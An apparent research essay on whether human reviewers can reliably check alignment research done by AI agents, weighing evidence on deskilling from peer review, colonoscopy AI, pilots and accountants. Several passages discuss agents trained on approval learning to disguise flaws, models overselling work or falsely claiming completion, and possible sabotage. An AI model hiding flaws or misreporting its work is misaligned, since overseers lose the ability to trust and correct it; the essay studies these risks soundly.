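Carlsmith is nevertheless optimistic, because success with empirical research could help to automate the rest. Once agents can do empirical alignment research that humans trust, developers could run a huge number of them to test methods of supervision, study how training on some tasks affects behaviour on others, and look for ways to detect scheming. Developers could then use what they learn to get trustworthy conceptual work from AI as well. This last step is difficult because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure whether good performance has carried over to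 tasks they can't evaluate. Even if a supervision method worked on every problem with a known answer, reviewers would still have to judge whether it works on problems without one.

He is also somewhat reassured that other fields share the problem. If companies can't evaluate what their agents produce, they will also be slower to automate capabilities research and other science, so they will spend heavily on solving it. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and that the solutions may come too late, after AI progress has already sped up.

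### Why AI's mistakes might be harder to catch

Leike himself warned in his 2023 talk that AI would have an incentive to make alignment proposals that look good but have fundamental flaws humans would struggle to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-produced research might be harder to catch than those in human research, and these apply even if no agent is attempting sabotage.

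First, developers train agents on human approval. Where human judgement is systematically wrong, this teaches agents to produce work that looks right to reviewers, and the remaining mistakes will be ones reviewers don't notice. In an online discussion of Leike's proposal, *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment*, one commenter went further and argued that rewarding strategies that look promising to reviewers also rewards strategies that fool them, so evaluation is not really easier than generation. One reply was that it is very unclear how big a problem this is for alignment research.

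The dispute depends on whether training teaches the agent to correct its flaws or to disguise them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 of the agent's results are flawed. Ten have obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 90%, and ten have subtle flaws, of which they catch 10%, so they catch ten of the 20. Developers then train the agent until it no longer makes the kinds of mistake that reviewers caught, which leaves one obvious flaw and nine subtle ones. Reviewers who are just as skilled as before now catch an average of only 1.8 of the ten. Their detection rate has dropped from 50% to 18%, but the training has still helped, because the number of flaws they miss has fallen from 10 to 8.2. If the agent had disguised two of the nine obvious flaws instead of correcting them, reviewers would miss ten flaws, as many as before the training. If it had disguised more than two, they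 would miss more than before.

Nobody has measured how often training corrects flaws and how often it disguises them. Redwood Research's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Training on approval could produce this behaviour, but so could other causes, and the post draws on its writer's own experience.

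AI agents may also make kinds of mistake that reviewers have never seen. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests another model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to that model. A human researcher is unlikely to do that. A reviewer who saw the file name would understand the problem at once, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, which few reviewers would check for. This problem may shrink as reviewers gain experience, since a laboratory can warn them about any mistake it has seen before, but it would return if each new model made new mistakes.

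Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. A human reviewer can usually take some reassurance from agreement among five research groups, but much less from agreement among five copies of an agent.

The amount of research is also a problem, because more results contain more flaws in total and reviewers in a hurry catch fewer of them. Leike conceded to Filan that if AI systems did as much alignment research as millions of people, humans could not look at it all in detail and would miss many important bugs. Of the five problems, this is the easiest for a laboratory to control, because it can accept fewer results if it is willing to move more slowly.

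Finally, solutions for very capable systems may rest on arguments that no human can follow. These arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI system has drawn from patterns in vast amounts of data. Reviewers could avoid being misled by such arguments if they rejected any they didn't understand, but they might then have to turn down a solution that works.

A flaw can also do more damage once agents choose how to measure success. If an agent proposes a bad metric and reviewers accept it, all the research later agents do to improve their scores on it inherits the flaw.

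Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI-produced research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research. They acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. They report no experiment in which reviewers looked for flaws in matched human and AI work, but they suggest a helpful one in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Deliberately hidden errors may differ from accidental ones, so this experiment would not establish how common accidental errors are.

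AI-produced research may also be easier to check in some respects. An agent can record every step, repeat an experiment on request and rewrite a confusing argument as often as a reviewer likes. In a review under Wentworth's first post, a critic raises the possibility of training AI to explain its answers as helpfully as it can for its audience, but doubts that anyone could tell whether the training had worked for alignment research, because the audience can't test explanations on that subject.

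### Why later research might not expose the mistakes

Most sciences get by without reliable reviewers, because researchers who build on a false result usually find out eventually. Bowkis and colleagues credit this process with much of the progress of physics, where hypotheses are comparatively easy to test. It works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Even a field that corrects some of its errors does not necessarily become more reliable every year. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong at any given time without its researchers being able to tell which.

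The process can break down for alignment in two ways. Wentworth's client doesn't realise that anything has gone wrong, so doesn't try to correct it. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers may learn that a technique has failed only after they have deployed a misaligned model.

Leike has a good example of feedback working. Early in his career, he thought there was a reasonable chance that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, wouldn't work in time. When he and his colleagues tried it, people came to prefer the resulting language models to a model 100 times larger without this training. He told Filan that researchers can similarly measure and improve other alignment methods step by step, and he thought this had a good chance of producing the AI researcher his plan called for.

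Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the lessons from safe experiments will still hold for a model capable enough to do serious harm. Developers may find their mistakes in time if each new model differs only slightly from the last and its early failures are mild. But they can't count on that, because a more capable model may fail in ways that its predecessors could not, and the tests on those predecessors would not have looked for those failures.

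### Where reviewers keep an advantage

How much easier it is to check a result than to produce it depends mainly on what the result claims:

| Claim | Work needed to check it | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A stated theorem is true | Far less than finding the proof, if the proof is written out in full | Whether the theorem applies to a real model |
| A model misbehaved in a test | Little: read the record and repeat the test | Whether the test was fair, and whether the behaviour would occur elsewhere |
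| A method raised an agreed score | Less than finding the method, since the reviewer reruns one method and not all the failed attempts | Whether the comparison was sound and the score was more than luck |
| A search found no misbehaviour | Perhaps as much as the search itself | Where else to look |
| The evidence shows that a more capable model will be safe | Possibly no less than making the case in the first place | Almost everything, including whether the experts agree on something false |

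The claims at the top of the table are the easiest to check, and those at the bottom matter most for deciding whether to deploy a model. Checking any of them takes skill, but skill probably makes the most difference for scores and for searches that found nothing. Anyone with the code can rerun a method, but only someone who knows how such experiments go wrong will ask whether the comparison model was trained enough, or notice that the search left out a whole class of behaviour. Even a reviewer whose skills haven't faded may do badly at checking the broadest safety claims.

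Preliminary experiments at OpenAI suggest that people need some skill before help is useful to them. Leike told Filan that when people who could not program tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help, they didn't know what to ask it. Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion about better software for reviewers. Whoever designs tools for reviewing alignment research would need to know which mistakes reviewers make. Aircraft designers, for example, once stopped pilots from confusing two identical levers by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever, but they first had to know that pilots were confusing the two.

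Wentworth's remedy is for the people who delegate the work to become more expert themselves. He thinks even partial improvements would help, because a client who understands somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more. By the same reasoning, reviewers who lost part of their skill would catch less, well before they became as helpless as the client in the sketch. Leike seems to agree that expertise is valuable. He told Filan that he would love to see more people attempt theoretical work on alignment, even though it is hard, because they would at least become good at evaluating an AI researcher's attempts at it.

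## Must a reviewer keep doing research to judge it well?

In his remark about theoretical work, Leike assumes that people learn to judge research by attempting it. The argument about lost skill depends on a stronger claim, that people who learned this way become worse judges once they stop doing research. Most of what researchers say about the value of hands-on work supports only the first claim.

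### What a training curve tells an experienced researcher

The usual argument for reviewers needing hands-on experience is that much of what researchers know is tacit. Bisht and colleagues take this idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in 1966 that nobody could put such knowledge into words. Their examples come from laboratory science, but there are also examples in machine learning.

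While a model trains, software plots its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The loss usually falls steeply at first and then more slowly. In the earlier PGR example, the agent had trained the comparison model too little. A researcher who has trained many similar models might look at that model's loss curve and sense a problem before identifying it. A laboratory could try to turn this intuition into a rule, such as "check that the curve has flattened". But researchers normally shrink the steps in which a model learns as training goes on, and tiny steps flatten the curve even if the model still has plenty to learn. A run that shrank its steps too early would therefore pass. The laboratory could add rules about step size and the amount of data, but an experienced researcher might still notice problems that the rules missed.

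Interviewers can sometimes put more of this knowledge into words than its holders can. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The list became a training programme for new nurses. An AI laboratory could interview its own researchers in the same way while they still run experiments. However, somebody would have to keep the list up to date, because the signs of a faulty experiment, unlike those of infection in babies, change as methods change.

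### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks people can learn to judge a field without working in it. He and Robert Evans call the ability to discuss and judge a field's work interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do that work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea of interactional expertise to a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that a computer without a body could never have humanlike intelligence. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman severely disabled from birth who had become fluent through conversation. Collins concluded that somebody has to play tennis before there is any tennis talk to learn, but that one person can learn what playing involves just by talking to players.

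Collins, a sociologist, tested the idea on himself. For about ten years he had spent more time with physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space-time) than with other sociologists, though he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how one of these physicists asked Collins and a second physicist seven technical questions. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

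None of the judges or contestants had to find a mistake. A second test, in 2015, was closer to reviewing because Collins also marked other people's answers. The markers did not see who had written each answer. They scored each one from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4, so the maximum for eight questions was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from Collins | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
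|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 |
| 3 other physicists and astronomers from the same department | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 |

Collins marked the specialists' answers ten points higher than those of their departmental colleagues, and the specialists, when they did the marking, put the gap at eight points. A general training in physics was not enough to tell the answers apart. Two physicists from a university that did little work on gravitational waves gave the specialists an average of 22 and every other group an average of 18, and one of the two marked almost at random.

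This is fairly good evidence that someone who has never done the work can recognise a competent answer, but much weaker evidence that they can find flaws. The poor answers came from people who did not know the subject, whereas a reviewer has to find errors in the work of an agent that knows the subject well, often in code or data. Collins could also have done well by repeating what physicists tell one another, including any mistakes they shared. A closer test would be to plant errors in an analysis and check whether people like Collins find as many as practising physicists do.

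### How his knowledge went out of date

By 2015 Collins was attending about one physics meeting a year, and one test question showed that his knowledge was out of date. The question was why a future detector should be underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of air moved by the wind, and he marked the physicists down for answering differently. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the wind mattered little and that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. In the worked example of lost skill, reviewers were assumed to accept every sound result, but a reviewer as out of date as Collins would also reject some sound ones and feel sure of being right.

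Collins thought a short conversation would have corrected technical errors like this, but he found it much harder to recover his sense of whom to believe. In the first two days after the detectors picked up a promising signal that September, he saved 104 emails from 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20. He reckoned he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When a physicist told him that an odd argument was less odd considering who had made it, Collins didn't know the person and couldn't judge what that meant. Reviewers of AI research may have fewer characters to learn, since many copies of an agent share the same habits, but they would have to start again with each new model.

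Interactional expertise also depends on having practitioners to talk to. If agents did all the research, human reviewers could talk only to the agents or to other people who had stopped doing research. Talking to the agents might keep the reviewers up to date, but they would be learning how to judge the work from the systems that produced it.

### Which condition for good intuition does a reviewer lose?

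Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while Klein had largely studied fire commanders whose intuition works. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer valid cues, which are reliable signs of what is happening or what will happen next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions, but stock pickers don't, however long they practise, because public information contains almost no valid cues to a stock's future price.

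A reviewer who stops running experiments mainly loses feedback, since the cues, such as loss curves and tables of results, are as visible as before. A researcher who suspects a bug in their own code can check that afternoon, but a reviewer who suspects the same bug writes a comment and may never hear what came of it. The feedback that does arrive can mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early twentieth century who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease to the patients he suspected would get it. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly rejects sound results could become overconfident, because if nobody follows up the rejected work, nobody discovers that it was sound.

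If reviewers mainly need feedback, the claim that they have to do research is too strong. A laboratory could rerun some of the experiments its reviewers had judged and tell them whether they were right. This would give them much of the feedback they would get from doing research, though they would learn less about problems that researchers fix before writing anything up.

Doing research by hand may also not keep a reviewer's knowledge of the cues up to date. If agents make mistakes that human researchers don't, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, someone who debugs their own code every day still won't learn what the agents' mistakes look like. For the broadest safety judgements, neither condition holds even now. Nobody gets quick, clear feedback on whether a much more capable model would be safe to deploy, so researchers have had little chance to develop an intuition about it that they could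 lose.

Skill in one part of a job doesn't guarantee skill in another. Auditors may be good at checking figures such as the money customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A reviewer could likewise be good at finding bugs and bad at noticing that an agent is hiding something. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't reliably tell from their confidence which of their intuitions to trust, so a reviewer whose knowledge was out of date might feel as sure as before.

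Their conditions apply to intuition, and reviewers can also reason. A reviewer with a week to spend on a result can recalculate the figures and read the code line by line. But there is usually too much code to read it all with equal care, and intuition helps the reviewer decide where to look.

### Referees over fourteen years

Scientific journals have some of the best long-term data on how reviewers' performance changes. Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch studied almost 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 referees for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors rated every review from 1 to 5. According to Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010), 92% of referees got worse over the study's 14 years, and the other 8% improved only slightly. Science News' *Peer review*, which covered an earlier presentation of the data, put the typical decline at 0.04 points a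 year. At that rate, the average referee would take 12.5 years to fall half a point, which Callaham and McCulloch considered the smallest change that would matter to an editor. Referees with above-average ratings declined about half as fast as the rest.

A decline that slow would hardly matter before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. But the study did not compare referees who had stopped doing research with those who had continued, and the editors rated the quality and usefulness of a review, not the share of flaws it caught. The referees may not have lost any skill. Callaham, who was the journal's editor-in-chief, suspected that the decline came mainly from a loss of motivation. In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, he admitted that he was no longer willing to set out his concerns in as much detail as he once had.

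Callaham and Tercier (2007) looked for traits that predict a good review in an earlier study of the same journal, *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*. They surveyed 306 referees who had written 2,856 reviews. Before adjustment for other differences, referees who had finished their training within the past ten years had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. Having led a grant-funded research project made no significant difference. Together, the traits predicted an acceptable review hardly better than chance.

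Callaham and Tercier also summarise Black's study of referees for 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, which comes closest to testing whether reviewers have to keep doing research. Current researchers did not write better reviews than other referees. Referees under 40 and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these two traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. The finding counts against the idea that people judge research much worse as soon as they stop doing it. It does not show that people who have never done research can judge it, since referees for medical journals have usually done some.

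Reviewing a lot may also make people more lenient. *Annals* gives no evidence on this, but *On the determinants of journal rejection rates*, a study of the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that referees with more reviewing experience were more likely to recommend acceptance. Seniority seemed to have the same effect until the analysis took the number of past reports into account. Experienced referees may have learned to stop rejecting good papers over small faults, so leniency does not necessarily make them worse. In a safety assessment, though, the same leniency could let serious flaws through.

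### Laboratory heads who no longer do experiments

Many laboratory heads have not done an experiment themselves for years, yet they direct research and decide which results to publish. If people had to keep doing research to judge it, we would expect science to be in worse shape than it is. Collins makes a similar point about managers of technical projects, comparing their position to his own among the physicists.

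Some scientists think their senior colleagues judge worse. One reader of the Retraction Watch article, writing about biology and immunology, complained that many laboratory heads were out of touch with techniques and did not even read the methods section. The reader wrote that a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student who used the technique would know when it could not have produced the reported data. Others described professors who passed their refereeing to students and sent off the reviews almost unchecked. These are anecdotes, but Callaham agreed that delegation was common. Some ratings of senior referees may therefore reflect juniors' work, which makes it harder to tell from the journal data how well senior scientists judge.

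Laboratory heads also have two advantages that reviewers of automated research could lose. They first learned by doing, and what they learned can remain useful after the methods change. Collins and Evans call using expertise from one field in another "referred expertise". *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on their work, gives the example of a physicist running a telescope project. Today's alignment researchers would still have such experience to draw on if they stopped running experiments tomorrow, but people who join the field after agents have taken over the experiments might not.

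A laboratory head who doubts a result can also have a student repeat the measurement, or ask a postdoctoral researcher whether the curve looks right. These juniors are in practice, and their experience makes up for what the head has forgotten, so the success of such laboratories doesn't show that a whole organisation can stop doing research and still judge it well.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, have tried something close to running a laboratory without those juniors. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they gave groups of agents a topic but no scientific ideas, and had a fresh agent review every result. Within weeks the agents had produced so much work in optimisation theory and physical science that the two researchers estimated they would need months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but wrote that they lacked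 the time, "and for some results perhaps the ability", to decide which results deserved trust.

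## Do experts lose the ability to spot errors after working with AI?

The most direct evidence on whether experts get worse at finding things after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and, while slowly withdrawing it, looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Several hospitals have introduced AI systems that analyse the live video and mark possible polyps, the general name for such growths. Hospitals record the findings of each examination, so researchers can compare the same doctors' unaided performance before and after they start using AI.

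The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This differs from a reviewer's detection rate because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. If half of all patients had an adenoma, for example, a doctor who found adenomas in 28.4% of patients would be catching 57% of the patients who have them, and a doctor who found them in 22.4% would be catching 45%. But the rate would also fall from 28.4% to 22.4% if the doctor's skill stayed the same and the share of patients with adenomas dropped from 50% to about 39%.

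### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. After the introduction, the doctors worked both with and without AI, because the centres were in a trial that switched it on or off according to the examination date. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months or so before AI arrived with those from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

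Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

The adenomas that the doctors stopped finding may have been the less dangerous ones. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and cancer in six patients before AI and eight after. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.03. The study could therefore have missed a fall of nearly half in the rate at which doctors found advanced adenomas.

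Some later commentaries misdescribe the study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, says the decline occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, but the study included no inexperienced ones, and years since graduation did not significantly predict how often a doctor found an adenoma. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a decline after doctors stopped using AI, but they were still using it on other days.

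### Other explanations for the Polish decline

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might have made doctors hurried or tired. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and many of the extra ones presumably replaced screening examinations, so the doctors may not have been much busier.

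A more serious possibility is that the patients changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment accounts for both age and sex, but it divides age only into under 60 and 60 or over. For 37% of patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination. The two periods also fell in different seasons, and people who came in from a waiting list in winter may have differed from those who came in autumn in ways nobody recorded.

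Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find. She also found it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a "signal", his term for a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

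Much of the fall came from doctors and centres that had started with high rates. The rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre where it had been highest, and from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre where it had been lowest. Among the endoscopists, the five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. The best endoscopists may have had the most to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good three months would also tend to be followed by a more ordinary three. Without the highest-scoring centre, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop small enough that chance could explain it with so many fewer patients.

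With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved by themselves before AI was introduced, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. An earlier trial of the same system found that it raised detection by about a fifth, so if the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the assisted rate might have been around 34%. The rates with and without AI would both be low if the patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors paid less attention whether the AI was on or not.

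Someone who looked only at the later period would have seen 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and might have concluded that the AI improved performance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group had already worked with it. A laboratory that compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant could make the same mistake, because the assistant would look more useful if it had already made the reviewers worse at working alone.

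### Three years in Japan and three phases in Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The researchers analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023, half with AI and half without, after matching the two groups of patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists did the examinations. The researchers excluded novices and divided the rest by whether their adenoma detection rate before AI arrived was above or below 25%.

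Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in skill in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract on the same data. They kept a running score of each group's unassisted examinations, in blocks of 50, and compared it with limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance. Doctors with high starting detection rates got better at working without AI. Those with low starting rates stayed between the two limits, so a small undetected decline is more plausible in that group.

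The doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the hospital had no comparison group that never used AI, so they might have improved even more without AI. The editorial in *Endoscopy* calls the study reassuring but also notes that some of the researchers developed the AI system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different worry, that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Doctors found more adenomas overall with AI but found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without it. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI. The two groups may also have differed in ways that matching did not remove, since the hospital did not assign patients at random. Misawa and colleagues reported no significant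 difference in advanced adenomas, at 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Together they did 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the seven inexperienced doctors had each done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judging the size by eye.

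The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Most of the gain that seemed to remain after removal arose because some doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. With each doctor's starting level taken into account, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34).

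Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the doctor who improved had only 47 examinations in the last phase.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When researchers measured unassisted work | On days without AI, while AI stayed in use on others | In rooms without AI, while AI stayed in use in others | After the removal of AI |
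| Time covered | About 3 months before and after | 3 years | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| What counted as a find | Any adenoma, or cancer | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unassisted result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 27.2% |

### How far the three studies disagree

The Polish and Norwegian results for experienced doctors are closer than they first appear, and chance could explain the gap even if both studies had measured the same thing. The confidence intervals for their odds ratios overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For doctors who start at 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23%, so the Norwegian data are compatible with a loss of roughly five percentage points. A rough calculation that treats the studies as independent puts the Polish odds ratio at 0.74 times the Norwegian one, with a 95% interval of 0.54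 to 1.03, which includes 1, or no difference.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may last only while doctors use AI for some of their work, and disappear after they stop. This would explain why there was a decline in Poland but not in Norway. It doesn't explain why there was none in Japan, where doctors also kept switching between rooms with and without AI. Perhaps the Polish doctors would have adapted if the study had run longer, or perhaps ordinary learning hid a loss in Japan.

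The outcome measures might also explain some of the difference. If the Polish doctors mainly stopped finding tiny adenomas, the change would not show up in a study that counted only polyps of 5 mm or more. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this, although the Polish results are not broken down by size.

The conflicting studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, a physician and researcher who worked on the Polish and Norwegian papers and the Japanese abstract. He told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect. On present evidence, experienced doctors' unassisted detection rate may fall somewhat, but a large and lasting loss looks unlikely if they keep doing the work themselves.

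### Lost ability or lost attention?

If the Polish decline was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors did nearly half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI. Osmani also doubted that someone with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The decline looks more like a lapse of attention, in which people who are used to searching with help search less thoroughly alone. Some commentators called it automation bias, but the doctors had no AI output to accept in the examinations they did without AI.

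Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to work without it, and they cite two studies in support. In a mammography experiment, readers detected less when they expected AI support. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking polyps. The eye-tracking study measured what people do while the AI is on, so it doesn't show whether the habit continues once the AI is off.

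Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be sensible while the AI is on but harmful when it is off. If this interpretation is right, the doctors should also have got better at something, but none of the three studies was designed to measure that.

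The difference between lost attention and lost ability matters to a laboratory because attention can return as soon as people know they need it, whereas ability takes practice to rebuild. The Norwegian study can't distinguish between the two because its experienced doctors did their last-phase examinations about four months, on average, after their examinations with AI. They may have lost nothing, lost attention but recovered it at once, or lost some ability but regained it through practice.

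A laboratory could test whether reviewers miss errors through lack of effort or lack of skill by adding a step to the planted-error test that Gan and Gan propose. Reviewers would first judge a set of results under normal conditions. They would then judge a comparable set with plenty of time, having been told that every result in it contains an error. Reviewers who found many more errors in the second set had probably not been looking hard enough in the first. Those who still missed them would lack the skill, or at least the skill for that kind of error.

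### Pilots who could still fly

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and seem to keep some skills much better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). Inside Science describes the stages. With the autopilot off, the pilots still followed the computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they had to work out their direction from the instruments. With everything off, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were, where they were going and where they should be going.

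The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with what Casner called "flat-out intellectual work". *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner thought that whether pilots kept these cognitive skills might depend on how actively engaged they stayed while the automation was flying.

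This differs from Bainbridge's expectation that operators in industrial plants would lose manual control skills along with knowledge of the process. It is worse for reviewers, because almost all their work is intellectual. A reviewer's equivalent of knowing the aircraft's position might be keeping track of which assumptions a line of research depends on and what the next result should look like if they are true. Someone could lose that and still read code fluently. But Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had already used automation for years and had no earlier scores for them, so they can't show how much of the weakness was new.

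### Accountants without their software

The case closest to reviewing research comes from an accounting firm. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied what happened when the firm stopped using software that automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants have to write down the value of these assets over time. The software was not AI in the modern sense, but the accountants had used it for more than a decade, according to Scientific American.

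Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that when the firm removed the software during a reorganisation, the accountants could not do the task without it, which caused serious problems for clients. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling, because the loss had little visible effect while the software worked. Over ten years, some staff may have joined after the software took over the task, so the accountants who could not do it may have included people who never learned it as well as people who forgot it.

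*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the case, describes how the accountants lost their skill. As the firm relied more on the software, both the accountants and the organisation became complacent. People paid less attention to their work, to maintaining their competence and to checking the software's output. Neither the workers nor their managers necessarily noticed the loss of skill. On this account, lost attention leads to lost ability, which would make an early lapse like the one in Poland worth taking seriously even if it is easy to reverse.

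The study covers one firm, and the researchers built their causal model from what happened there, without measuring how many errors the accountants could have caught each year. It does show that people who work close to a task every day can lose the ability to do it. It is weaker evidence about the ability to judge the work, since an accountant who can't produce the figures unaided might still recognise a wrong one. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants' habit of checking the software's output had also weakened.

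### From polyps to research results

The colonoscopy studies might underestimate how much skill a reviewer of automated research would lose. An endoscopist who uses AI still handles the camera and inspects the bowel. In automated research, AI would produce the work that the reviewer has to check, as the accountants' software did, and a reviewer whose agents run all the experiments may do none of the work that built their skill.

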